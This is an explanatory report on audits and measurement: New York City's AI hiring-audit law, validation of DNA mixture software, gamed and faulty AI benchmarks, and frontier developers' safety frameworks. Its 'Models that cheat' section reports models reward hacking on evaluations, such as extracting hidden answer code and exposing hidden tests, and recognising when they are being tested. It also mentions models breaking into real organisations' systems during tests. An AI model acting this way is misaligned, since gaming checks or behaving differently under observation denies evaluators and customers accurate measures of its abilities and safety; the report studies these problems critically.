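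The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law and wrote the detailed rules. The law firm DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) sets out when software "substantially assists" a decision under these rules. It does so if the employer relies on the output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule a conclusion based on other factors. An employer that gives a software score 60 per cent of the weight and an interview 40 per cent therefore needs an audit, while one that weights them equally and never lets the score overrule the interview does not, even if it uses the same software.

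The auditor must not have helped to develop, sell or use the tool, and must have no financial interest in the employer or the software company. But the city does not approve auditors, and the employer hires one itself, so auditors have some reason to please their clients, as in Gujarat.

Employers must also tell applicants that they use such a tool. Penalties run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day, so a violation lasting a year could cost up to $547,500. The law doesn't specify whether to count violations by tool, by applicant or by job advertisement.

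### The impact ratio

The main figure in an audit is the *impact ratio*, which is a group's selection rate divided by the rate of the most selected group. If the software selects 40 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women, the impact ratio for women is 30 per cent divided by 40 per cent, or 0.75. The auditor also calculates the ratio for racial and ethnic groups, and for combinations such as Black women.

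American federal agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence that a hiring method may be discriminatory, a rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.75 and keep using the software. But other discrimination laws still apply, and the published ratio could help someone sue.

The ratio does not measure whether the software picks good workers, so software that chose applicants at random would have a ratio close to 1. A low ratio does not prove discrimination either, because one group of applicants may have been better qualified. The audit does not cover age or disability, so software that rejected everyone over 50 could still have perfect ratios for sex and race. Auditors may also leave out any group that makes up less than 2 per cent of the data, which often removes Native Hawaiians, Pacific Islanders, American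 Indians and Alaska Natives.

For software that scores applicants, the auditor compares the share of each group that scored above the median. Employers rarely use the median as their cutoff. In a pool of 100 men and 100 women, 50 of each might score above the median, so the published audit would show a ratio of 1. If the employer interviews only the top 20, and 15 of those are men, the selection rates are 15 per cent for men and 5 per cent for women, and the actual ratio is 0.33.

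*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) collected 116 audits from 44 reports and found further problems with the data. An auditor may pool data from several employers that use the same software, so an employer can post an audit that contains little or no data about its own applicants. Where real data are scarce, the auditor may use test data. One audit used scores from a random number generator, so its results did not measure how the software treats applicants.

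Missing information was more common. In 83 per cent of the audits, some applicants had not given their race or sex, and the auditor left them out of the ratios. If software selects 40 of 100 men and 36 of 100 women, the ratio for women is 0.9. But if another 50 applicants did not give their sex, and all were women whom the software rejected, it selected only 36 of 150 women, and the true ratio is 0.6. If it selected all 50, women did better than men, and the ratio for men is 0.7.

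Gerchick and colleagues calculated this kind of worst case for the published ratios and found that the true value could be below 0.8, the usual threshold, for 70 per cent of them. They acknowledge that the missing applicants are unlikely to all belong to one group. When they assumed that these applicants had the same mix of backgrounds as the rest, the true value could still be below the threshold for 28 per cent of the ratios.

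### The search for the audits

In autumn 2023, Wright and colleagues had 155 Cornell University students search for audits and notices as a job seeker might, for up to 30 minutes per employer. The researchers then checked what the students had found and wrote to the employers in case the search had missed something.

| | Employers | Posted an audit | Posted a notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advertising jobs in New York City | 267 | 14 | 12 |
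| Not advertising jobs there | 124 | 4 | 1 |
| All | 391 | 18 | 13 |

Most of the employers had hired Cornell graduates, so the sample is weak evidence about shops or restaurants. Before sampling, the researchers also expanded their list with employers already known to have posted audits, which probably made posting look more common than it was.

The 95 per cent of employers with no visible audit may not all have ignored the law. An employer may not use such software, or may use it in a way that the law does not cover. It may never have heard of the law, or be waiting for an auditor. It may have an audit but be keeping it private, or have posted it where nobody could find it. Some of these are violations and some are not, but an outsider cannot tell which applies. Wright and colleagues call this situation *null compliance*.

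Nobody knows how many of the 391 employers should have posted an audit. The 18 posted audits would mean 90 per cent compliance if the law covered 20 employers, but only 9 per cent if it covered 200. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' letters, 23 said that the law did not apply to them. They may all have been right, but an employer that wanted to avoid an audit would give the same answer.

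Applicants were never very likely to use the audits to avoid employers with biased software, though the law was supposed to work partly that way. Trained students looking for audits often found nothing after clicking through 17 to 19 pages, and none of the audits they did find explained enough to help someone decide whether to apply. An applicant can ask for a human to review the application instead, but the employer usually doesn't have to agree. Employers also don't have to publish anything about bias among their human reviewers, so the applicant can't tell whether a human would be fairer.

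### Good results and missing ones

Wright and colleagues counted 386 impact ratios in the reports that employers had posted, and only nine were below 0.8. But auditors told researchers in a companion study that many, if not most, of the tools on the market fell below 0.8. Several auditors also had clients who had paid for an audit and then declined to post it.

An employer with a bad ratio has a good reason not to publish it. The ratio would give evidence to anyone who wants to sue for discrimination, and a lawsuit could cost far more than the city's penalties. An employer that publishes nothing also looks the same as one with no software to audit. One employer took down a report that had shown ratios below 0.8 for two groups, although it may have done so because it stopped using the tool in New York.

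Employers in New York can keep bad audit results to themselves, so the public record would be too favourable even if, unlike in Gujarat, nobody falsified a result.

Gerchick and colleagues later collected 116 audits. More than half contained at least one ratio below 0.8, so employers and software companies do publish unfavourable figures. A single low ratio is weak evidence of bias, though, because an audit can contain a dozen or more ratios, and one or two applicants can push a small group's ratio below 0.8. Some employers probably do hide bad results, but neither study can show how many.

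### The Comptroller's review

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published a review of the city's enforcement of the law up to June 2025, and called enforcement "ineffective". *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, by Timko and Schmidt, summarises the review in detail. They write for DCI Consulting Group, which sells bias audits and would gain from stricter enforcement, but their figures match DLA Piper's.

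The department had mostly waited for complaints. It received only two in two years, according to *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, a software vendor's blog post. When the Comptroller's staff called the city's 311 line to complain about hiring software, three-quarters of their calls never reached the department. One caller was told to take the complaint to the employer. Even if the phone line had worked, few people would have complained, because rejected applicants seldom know that software was involved.

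The department had also checked the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, which concerned the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and how companies had posted the results. The department had not used its enforcement workbook for such checks or consulted the city's technology office.

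These were only potential violations. A bigger limitation is that all 32 companies had published an audit. The department had therefore checked employers that had at least tried to comply, and missed any that had ignored the law completely.

The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance, but the law leaves little evidence of whether employers comply. It accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised to route complaints properly, train its staff, consult the technology office and check that employers renew their audits every year. But it declined to study why it received so few complaints, to create a process for finding violations without them, or to fully investigate the potential violations the Comptroller had found. Wright and colleagues had thought that the law gave the department no power to look for violations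 itself. The Comptroller concluded that the department had this power but rarely used it.

The department has since become more active in general. According to WilmerHale's *Don't Try This In New York City* (2026), its new commissioner, Sam Levine, made algorithmic decisions an early priority, and the mayor gave the department more money, staff and technical expertise. The extra staff will help with null compliance only if some of them question employers that have posted nothing.

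### Software that interprets mixed DNA

New York's law is vague, but a proper technical standard might not fix the trouble there. Crime laboratories have such a standard for software that interprets mixtures of DNA from several people. The software calculates how many times more probable the DNA evidence is if a suspect contributed to the sample than if he did not. A wrong answer could help convict an innocent person.

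A laboratory has to test the software before using it on real cases. In 2020 the standards board of the American Academy of Forensic Sciences published ASB 018, a standard for these tests. *Compliant But Unsatisfactory* (Jin, Asemota and colleagues, 2026) compares the standard with five reports from four laboratories, all on a program called STRmix. The paper treats the reports as audits, although the laboratories were testing software they wanted to use, and the developer appears to have done some of the work.

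All five reports met the standard on a permissive reading. Three were older than the standard, which suggests that it required little that laboratories weren't already doing. The table shows how a laboratory could comply without answering the important question.

| What the standard asks for | What was enough to comply | What could remain unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Address accuracy and related measures | Report results without first saying what error rate is acceptable | Whether the software is accurate enough |
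| Evaluate the analyst's inputs | Change an input and see whether the answer rises or falls | How often analysts' mistakes cause wrong answers |
| Test samples like those in real cases | State that the software is fit for its purpose | Whether the test samples resembled real cases |
| Perform "sufficient" studies | Test any number of samples without justifying it | Whether the results would hold up in a larger test |

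The analyst's inputs matter because the analyst has to tell the software how many people's DNA is in the sample. In one New York report, analysts underestimated the number of people in 25 of 40 five-person mixtures, and some of these mistakes led the software to miss contributors. Two of the other laboratories gave the software the correct number in their main accuracy tests, which an analyst with a real crime sample cannot do.

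Maryland's laboratory found false positive rates of up to 1.3 per cent and false negative rates of up to 16 per cent. It reported that the software had performed "as expected", but had not said beforehand what it expected. The laboratories did not use the errors recorded in any of the five reports to decide which kinds of sample the software should not be used on, although this was a main purpose of the tests. This is a form of decoupling, in which organisations follow a policy without achieving its purpose.

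The study has limits. Jin and colleagues chose the most permissive reading to see how little a laboratory could do and still pass, and a real inspector might be stricter. They had five reports, out of probably about a hundred in the United States. Two of the researchers often testify as expert witnesses in cases involving such software. The study shows only that the tests left important questions open, not that STRmix gives wrong answers in court.

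Such tests can protect defendants when they set limits. In two federal cases, *Ortiz* and *Johnston*, courts excluded the software's results because the samples fell outside the range that the laboratory had tested successfully. If a laboratory sets no limits, the defence has no such range to cite.

### Audit washing

Critics of AI audits use the term *audit washing* for an audit that lends credibility to a faulty system. Proving a case of audit washing would require evidence that the system was faulty and that people trusted it because of the audit.

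The hiring audits provide some evidence of misplaced trust, or at least of attempts to create it. Gerchick and colleagues found that one software company claimed its audit had ensured its screening was "not influenced by any biases", although the public version of the audit did not give the number of applicants in each group. One auditor announced that tools had "passed", including some for which most applicants' race or sex was unknown. The researchers found no published audit in which this auditor had failed a tool. However, the researchers did not show that the tools were biased, and job seekers who never find the audits can hardly be reassured by them.

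There is better evidence that an audit standard led people to trust the DNA software. In *United States v. Anderson*, a federal court counted compliance with the standards, including one from the board behind ASB 018, in favour of admitting a program's results. Here too, nobody has shown that the results were wrong. The certificate at Ali Enterprises is a much clearer case of audit washing, because the factory was dangerous and its owners relied on the certificate to dismiss a warning. These studies show how audit washing could happen with AI systems, but they don't contain a proven case of it.

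### The case for a weak law

Even a poor audit law creates public records. A federal regulator would normally see an employer's impact ratios only after pursuing a complaint, but Local Law 144 made hundreds of them public. Gerchick and colleagues could expose the random scores and the missing applicants only because the law required employers to publish their audit results.

The law also gave employers an initial duty that the city can tighten later, and it created work for auditors. Eleven firms produced the audits in the collection, and three of them produced more than half. With so few firms, the city could improve many audits at once by setting better rules for auditors. At least one employer told Wright and colleagues that it had stopped using such tools for jobs in New York City in order to comply, though nobody knows whether its applicants were better off.

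Records alone do not lead to action. In *AI auditing*, Birhane, Steed and colleagues (2024) reviewed AI audits by academics, journalists, regulators and others, and found that only some led to consequences for the system or its owner.

Gerchick and colleagues recommend that employers register an audit with the regulator before they use a tool, and that the regulator keep all audits in one public place. This would stop employers from replacing an old audit with a new one at the same web address, which several had done. Auditors should also report results at the cut-offs that employers use. None of this would reveal an employer that wrongly decides that the law does not cover it. To find such employers, the city could require every large employer to declare what hiring software it uses and how much weight it gives the output, since a false declaration is easier to punish than saying nothing.

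The most obvious omission is a pass mark, but requiring software to reach 0.8 would give employers and software companies more reason to choose flattering data or a lenient auditor. The city would then probably need something like the reformed scheme in Gujarat.

Illinois regulates the outcome directly. Since January 2026, its civil rights law has prohibited employers from using AI in employment decisions if it has a discriminatory effect, according to National Law Review's *States Take Aim at AI in Employment Decisions* (2026). A clean audit would not make such an effect lawful. But someone still has to detect the effect, and rejected applicants see only their own results, so enforcing the Illinois law may require the kind of records that New York has begun to collect.

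## AI capability benchmarks used as targets

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks on which researchers score and compare AI systems. Developers advertise the scores when they launch a model, and customers use them to choose one. In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark used across the industry. Its staff had found that some of the problems were in leading models' training data, and that the tests for many problems rejected correct answers. In July it withdrew its support for the replacement it had recommended.

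Models were improving at the same time, since scores also rose on new tests whose answers were not public, but the published figures had become a poor measure of that improvement.

### What goes into a score

A tester gives the model a set of tasks and uses a rule to determine which answers are correct. Software called a *harness* passes each task to the model, gives it tools such as a text editor, and controls how much of its earlier work the model can still use. The tester also decides how many attempts the model gets. Each of these choices can change the score even if the model stays the same.

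SWE-bench Verified has 500 problems, but some do not run reliably on every tester's computers. GPT-5's published score of 74.9 per cent came from only 477 of them, according to *SWE-bench Verified*, a page by Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs the benchmark itself. If GPT-5 had failed the other 23 problems, its score on the full set would have been about 71.5 per cent. Epoch AI also leaves out 16 problems for the same technical reason, so a shortened set is not suspicious in itself. In February 2026 Epoch AI upgraded its harness and some other settings, and when it retested important models, their scores rose significantly.

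The number of attempts allowed can affect a score even more. The programmer Simon Willison noted that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 99.2 per cent "within four attempts" on a test of analysing compiled software. A model with a 50 per cent chance of solving each problem on a single attempt would solve about 94 per cent of them within four independent attempts.

Developers usually run these tests on their own models and publish the results themselves, whereas industrial plants in Gujarat had to hire an auditor. Outside organisations repeat many of the tests, but the developer's launch announcement generally comes first and reaches more people.

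Forlini (2026) writes in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* that a high benchmark score helps a company win customers and sometimes hire engineers and researchers. She compared archived copies of OpenAI's announcement of Astra on 3 September 2026 and found that several figures had changed after publication. The mathematics score of Anthropic's rival model, Fable 5.1, fell from 87.8 to 78 per cent and later rose to 83. Astra's rate of false statements fell from 4.2 to 2 per cent and then returned to 4.2. Other changes favoured Anthropic. OpenAI said that results vary by a few points between runs and that it had made corrections to give its best estimate.

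Two Stanford researchers told Forlini that companies can rerun tests under different conditions to get a higher score, a practice known as benchmaxxing. Nobody has shown that OpenAI did so here, and the figures' return to their original values looks more like confusion than a deliberate attempt to raise scores. But OpenAI does disclose that its scores are "the maximum at any effort", meaning that it tests a model at several settings for how long the model reasons and publishes the best result.

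### SWE-bench Verified

Each problem in SWE-bench Verified began as a real bug report or feature request in one of 12 open-source Python projects. The model gets the description and the code as it stood before a human programmer fixed it. After the model changes the code, the benchmark runs tests that the model has not seen. Some of these fail on the old code and should pass once the problem is fixed. Others check that the change has not broken anything else. The changed code must pass all the tests.

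Some tests in the original SWE-bench, from 2023, rejected correct fixes, and some problem descriptions left out what the tests required. In 2024, OpenAI therefore had software engineers review 1,699 of the problems, with three engineers reviewing each one, and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified.

Scores then rose quickly. OpenAI's launch chart for GPT-5 in August 2025 gave 30.8 per cent for GPT-4o, 69.1 for o3 and 74.9 for GPT-5, as PC Gamer's *OpenAI's performance charts in the GPT-5 launch video are such a mess* reports. (The chart drew the bars for 30.8 and 69.1 at the same height, which made GPT-5 look far ahead of both.) Over the next six months the best score rose only to 80.9 per cent. OpenAI wanted to know whether the slowdown came from the models or from the remaining problems.

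OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes the audit that followed. It covered the 138 problems that o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each one, and a further team checked any fault they reported. They found serious faults in 59.4 per cent:

| Fault | Share of the 138 problems |
|---|---|
| Tests demand a particular way of writing the solution | 35.5% |
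| Tests check for something the description does not mention | 18.8% |
| Other faults | 5.1% |

In one problem, the tests required a function called `get_annotation`, a name the human programmer happened to choose but the description did not mention. A model could fix the fault correctly, call its function something else and fail.

The 59.4 per cent applies only to problems that o3 did not reliably solve, which are more likely than the rest to be faulty. The faulty ones number 82, or about 16 per cent of the benchmark. A model that solved every other problem and none of these would score about 84 per cent. By early 2026 the best models were only about three points below that, so further improvement in programming could raise their scores very little.

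A model trained on the answers also had an advantage. The projects are public and developers train models on public code, so OpenAI used GPT-5 to question three models from different companies about the problems. All three reproduced some of the original fixes or problem descriptions. Claude Opus 4.5 reproduced a programmer's comment word for word, and Gemini 3 Flash gave details of a fix when prompted with little more than the problem's identification number. GPT-5.2 had also solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. Its reasoning on one of them referred to an option introduced in a later version of the software. The tests required that option, but the problem description did not ask for it.

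OpenAI concluded that higher scores increasingly reflected how much of the benchmark a model had seen in training, but it did not estimate how many points this exposure added. OpenAI competes on these scores and may have had its own reasons for wanting a different test. However, it published examples that others can check, and Epoch AI now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

### Faulty measures and gamed ones

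A faulty measure gives wrong results even when nobody is chasing the reward for a high score. The test that required `get_annotation` would have failed a good programmer who had never heard of SWE-bench. Gaming comes from people's behaviour, so it can happen even with an accurate measure. A developer that paid staff to write out the answers for its model to memorise would be gaming the benchmark, however good the tests were.

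When a model is trained on public code, benchmark answers may get into the training data unintentionally, which is a fault in a benchmark built from public material. The developer is gaming the benchmark if it looks for the answers, or finds them and leaves them in because they raise its scores. The audit does not show which of these happened, and it may have differed between companies.

The two problems also make each other worse. If a test requires a function name that appears only in the original fix, a model probably can't pass through programming skill alone, but it can pass if it has memorised the fix. A developer that removes the answers from its training data will then look worse than one that leaves them in.

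In February, OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro, which has longer and more realistic tasks and showed fewer signs of memorised answers. The best models' scores on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automatic filter flagged 286 tasks as suspicious. Of these, AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 to be broken, and human engineers judged 249 broken. OpenAI estimated that about 30 per cent of the benchmark's tasks were broken and retracted its recommendation.

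Some faults lowered scores because the tests rejected correct solutions, and others raised them because the tests checked so little that an incomplete fix could pass. If 30 per cent of the tasks were broken, a model that scored 80.3 per cent must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. It may have guessed or remembered what the tests required, or passed tests that were too easy. The score is therefore not a reliable minimum or maximum for what the model could do.

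Honest reporting does not solve this. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, reproduced OpenAI's reported SWE-bench Pro score for GPT-5.4 in its own run, according to its paper *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*. The score was evidently genuine, but OpenAI later found that the benchmark was broken.

### Testing 27 versions of a model

Developers can also test many versions of a model and publish only one version's score. On the leaderboard Chatbot Arena, members of the public enter a question, read answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The operator estimates each model's strength from how often it wins and against which opponents.

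Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that Meta had privately tested 27 model versions on the main leaderboard shortly before it released Llama 4. It tested another 16 on a separate image leaderboard. Google had ten private versions on the main leaderboard in the same three months, and academic laboratories had none. Developers did not have to publish the scores of versions they dropped. A later conference abstract of the paper adds that the one version made public after Meta's 27 tests took second place.

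Reporting only the best of several versions raises the score even if all the versions are equally good. Each score is based on a limited number of votes, so it depends partly on luck. If a developer enters 20 identical models and each score has a margin of error of 20 points either way, the highest score will be about 19 points too high on average. The developer can leave out the versions with unlucky scores, much as a Texas school could exempt pupils who were likely to fail.

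Singh and colleagues ran a small test of this by entering two identical copies of a model on Arena's leaderboard. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Arena correctly replied that the difference was only noise because the margins of error overlapped, but a developer allowed to keep the higher of the two scores still benefits from that noise.

Arena, the operator, had a better objection to the researchers' estimate of how much a developer could gain. Their simulation suggested a gain of about 50 points from testing 20 versions, although a summary in the same paper gives about 100 points from ten. These figures depend on how much the versions differ, which the researchers had to assume. Arena put the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and said it disappears after launch as new votes outweigh the lucky early ones.

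New votes remove the effect of luck but not real differences between versions. Arena thinks developers should use the votes to find their best model, which is reasonable if voters prefer the most useful version. Singh and colleagues doubted that they always do. When they trained a model on more data from the leaderboard, its win rate on a test designed to resemble the leaderboard rose from 23.5 to 49.9 per cent, with limited benefits on other tasks. Arena objected that this test has 500 fixed questions and uses an AI judge instead of voters, so it does not show what would happen on the leaderboard itself.

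Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard. They disclosed that they had begun the study after noticing that one of Cohere's models appeared there less often than its rivals. The operator denied favouring large companies and said that it let anyone test as many versions as it had room for. Willison thought the operator's first reply had skipped the most interesting point, that companies could choose their best result and hide the rest.

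LMArena, as the operator then called itself, published rules in September 2025 that still let companies test several versions of a model privately and discard some of them. Under these rules, a privately tested model's score is marked as preliminary until enough people have voted after its release. This addresses the luck in private test scores, but the public still can't see how many versions a company discarded. Singh and colleagues had asked for all scores to be published and for a limit on private versions, perhaps three at a time.

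Meta also faced reports that the scores it published for Llama 4 came from an internal version rather than the one it released. It denied artificially boosting the scores. Yann LeCun, its former chief AI scientist, later said the company had "fudged" the results, according to Forlini.

### One model, two scores

ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of small, unfamiliar games. The model has to work out the rules and the aim by playing, and its score depends on how many actions it needs compared with people. In September 2026 ARC Prize, the foundation behind the benchmark, reported two results for GPT-6 Astra, 62.7 and 99.9 per cent, in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

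The games and the model were the same, but the harnesses differed. The standard harness gives every company's model the same simple interface. The model can carry notes from one action to the next, but it loses the private reasoning behind them. The other harness uses features OpenAI built for its own models. It keeps the private reasoning, and when the record of a game gets too long, it summarises it instead of cutting off the oldest part.

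| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Harness with OpenAI's features |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

With OpenAI's features, Astra did better at the lowest reasoning setting than it did at the highest without them.

OpenAI had argued for this change before Astra came out, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). It said the standard harness made the earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol work out each game afresh after every action. With the two features on, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent. OpenAI added that ChatGPT uses both features, so the higher score was closer to what customers get.

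It is hard to call this gaming, since the features also make the model better at real work. The standard harness serves a different purpose, which is to compare models from different companies under the same conditions. ARC Prize has decided to publish both kinds of result, with labels.

Benchmark scores can mislead when reports omit which harness produced them. Many reports compared Astra's 99.9 per cent, scored on a different harness, with the 7.8 per cent that Sol had scored on the standard one, which suggests almost a thirteenfold improvement. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* admits that the technology news site had made this comparison itself. On the standard harness, the score rose from 7.8 to 62.7 per cent, an eightfold improvement.

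Marie (2026), in *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing*, complains that companies publish programming scores with very little information about the harness, the instructions or the method of testing. Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, proposes that every leaderboard should have an audit trail. It would include the results of any audits, checks for leaked answers, the hidden requirements in the tests, and a second score on a cleaner subset of the problems. A company could still choose its best result to publish, but customers would have more information with which to judge it.

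### Models that cheat

In all these cases, people at a company or a leaderboard made the choices, but a model can also exploit a test without anyone telling it to. Developers train models partly by rewarding them for passing automatic checks, which may teach a model to defeat the check when that is easier than doing the task. Researchers call this reward hacking. A company could then publish a false score without knowing it.

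In June 2026, the non-profit METR (2026) reported on its tests of GPT-5.6 Sol. METR estimates a model's *50 per cent time horizon*, which is the length of task the model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*, METR uses over 100 programming tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day.

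METR counted it as cheating when the model exploited a bug in the test environment or used a method that the task did not allow. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. In others, it put code into its intermediate submissions that revealed the hidden tests. METR detected cheating more often than with any other public model it had tested on the same harness, and the result depended almost entirely on how it scored these attempts:

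| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

An invented example shows why the figures differ so much. A model solves three of ten long tasks honestly, cheats on five and fails two. Its success rate is 30 per cent if cheating counts as failure, 60 per cent if the tester leaves those tasks out, and 80 per cent if cheating counts as success. Tasks of this length are therefore beyond the model's time horizon under the first rule and within it under the other two.

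METR normally counts cheating as failure. That suits a customer, who wants the work done properly. But a model that cheated might also have been able to solve the task honestly, so 11.3 hours could be too low. It could also be too high, because any cheating that METR failed to notice counted as success. METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. (It worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI had to approve its report before publication.)

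METR also saw Sol reason about the test environment. Some models can recognise a test and may behave differently in it, so good behaviour during a test is weaker evidence of good behaviour elsewhere.

Models differ a great deal in how often they cheat. In December 2026, UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often* reported results from the security company Gray Swan, which says it pays for its public assessments itself. Across 25 scenarios, OpenAI's newer GPT-6.2 Astra exploited the scoring 0.8 per cent of the time, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash 62.8 per cent. These rates probably depend heavily on the scenarios. A developer could also train a model to behave well in scenarios like these while it still cheats in others, which would make the cheating rate another gamed score.

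### How much of the rise was real

Faults and gaming do not explain most of the progress on these benchmarks. The fixes in SWE-bench Verified were already public when the original benchmark appeared in 2023, so GPT-4o had probably seen some of them too. Later models may have learned them more thoroughly, but that is unlikely to explain the whole rise from 30.8 to 80.9 per cent.

The results on ARC-AGI-3 are better evidence, because the ARC Prize Foundation scores models on games it has not published. With the standard harness, GPT-5.5 scored 0.4 per cent, GPT-5.6 Sol 7.8 per cent and Astra 62.7 per cent. With OpenAI's features, Astra needed fewer actions than the median human player on 96 per cent of the levels. The foundation called this a "step-function change" in what models can do, though it did not claim Astra had reached general human-level intelligence. Unlike most jobs, the games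 have fixed rules and clear goals.

In other independent tests, Astra's improvement was more uneven. According to TNW, the testing firm Artificial Analysis gave Astra the same overall score as its predecessor. The rate at which Astra invented answers on a knowledge test fell from 92 to 51 per cent, but it did worse on some other tasks, including customer support for a bank. A customer who had seen only the ARC-AGI-3 results would have expected a larger and more general improvement.

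Tests with unpublished questions provide a check on AI benchmark scores, roughly as the federal test did on Texas's pass rates. The federal test showed that pupils had learned something, but less than the state's pass rates suggested. AI test questions are harder to keep secret, because when a developer runs a model on its own servers, every question passes through them.

TecnoAndroid's *MiniMax M3.1 Flash sotto accusa* reports that in October 2026 an online commentator accused the Chinese company MiniMax of recording the questions when Artificial Analysis tested one of its models, then training its next model on them. The commentator changed a question so that its correct answer changed too, and said that only MiniMax's new model still gave the old answer. But the question was one of about 600 that Artificial Analysis had published, so the result suggests that the model had memorised a public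 question and is weak evidence that it was trained on the 5,400 secret ones. The accusation remains unconfirmed. A tester could keep its questions from developers by running models on its own computers, but many developers never release the files needed for this, and MiniMax released them only after Artificial Analysis had published its results.

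## Safety frameworks and audits of frontier AI developers

A safety framework is an AI developer's published set of rules on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it does when it finds them. From 2028, Illinois will require the largest developers to publish a framework, follow it, and hire an outside auditor every year to check that they do. The law does not require the auditor to judge whether the rules are strict enough or whether the company's models are safe.

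In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each disclosed that their models had broken into the systems of real organisations during tests. Both companies had safety frameworks at the time.

### Four things to check

An auditor of a frontier developer, a company that builds the most capable AI models, could check four things: whether the company has a safety framework, whether it followed the framework, whether its tests can detect danger, and whether its safeguards keep that danger under control. Anyone can check that the framework exists on the company's website. Checking that staff followed it takes records and interviews. Checking the tests means repeating them or running them on a model already known to be dangerous, and checking the safeguards means trying to defeat them.

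Mökander (2023), in *Auditing of AI*, distinguishes process-oriented audits, which examine how a company governs itself, from technology-oriented audits, which examine what its systems do. He argues that an effective audit needs both, but that researchers who work on one kind seldom talk to those who work on the other.

To see why the difference matters, suppose a landlord has a policy of testing every smoke alarm each month, and a caretaker presses every button on schedule. This confirms that the buzzers work, but if dust has blocked the sensors, the alarms will stay silent in a fire despite the perfect records.

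### A threshold from a 2026 system card

Developers usually release a new model with a *system card*, which describes the tests they ran and what they concluded. In *System Card: Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5* (2026), Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 had not crossed the CB-2 threshold, which concerns novel chemical or biological weapons. It also wrote that without safeguards the model "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". Both statements can be true, because helping someone with a known weapon is different from helping them invent one, but someone has to judge where to draw the line between the two.

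An auditor could confirm that Anthropic had a framework and followed it by checking that it had defined the threshold, run the tests it had promised and recorded its reasons. It would be harder to establish whether the tests could detect the danger. No developer can ask volunteers to build a new biological weapon, so developers have to use proxies, such as written questions, simulated tasks and expert opinion. A model might do worse on these than it would for a determined attacker, because the testers gave it poor tools or too few attempts, or because it recognised that it was being tested. If the tests catch seven dangerous models out of ten, a company that follows its framework perfectly will still miss the other three.

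Safeguards can also pass a large test and still have weaknesses. Suppose testers try 1,000 times to get forbidden help from a model and never succeed. The safeguards could still fail in up to about 0.3 per cent of similar attempts (a rule of thumb puts the upper limit, with 95 per cent confidence, at three divided by the number of attempts). If attackers made 100,000 such attempts, up to about 300 could succeed. Real attackers also look for methods the testers did not think of, so the number could be higher.

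Anthropic may well have judged Mythos 5 correctly, but an audit of its compliance with its framework would give the same result if the judgement were wrong.

### What the laws and pledges require

Several laws and promises now provide for outside checks on developers. They differ most in who chooses the checker:

| | What an outsider checks | Who chooses and pays | What becomes public |
|---|---|---|---|
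| Illinois SB 315 | Compliance with the law's rules on frameworks | The developer | A summary and a redacted report |
| California SB 813 | Whatever the client asks for, since no audit is compulsory | The client | The state's criteria for auditors |
| California AB 1405 | Controls that a company needs to comply with state law | Usually the audited company | The auditor's registration details |
| EU AI Act | The model and the developer's compliance | The European Commission | No automatic publication of results |
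| White House accord | Whether the company's controls work | The company | Reports go to a board committee |
| Embedded evaluators | As agreed with the company | As agreed with the company | As agreed with the company |

Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires audits of companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. Their safety frameworks must cover catastrophic risks, which the law defines as risks that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion of damage. A framework must describe the company's approach to ten subjects, including its thresholds, which the company sets itself, its safeguards, and the dangers of models that it uses only internally.

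California and New York already require similar plans, but the law firm Akerman pointed out that neither state had a clear way to verify that a developer followed its own plan. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the audit as part of a shift from documenting how a company manages risk to showing that its processes operate as intended. In Bromley and Powell's terms, this would close the gap between policy and practice but not the gap between means and ends.

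The penalties may encourage weak frameworks. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million from a company that breaks its own framework, and up to $3 million for each later violation. A developer that promised not to release a model unless its safeguards blocked 99 per cent of attacks in testing would break the law by releasing one that blocked 98 per cent. A developer that promised only to "consider appropriate safeguards" could legally release a model that blocked 90 per cent, as long as it had considered them.

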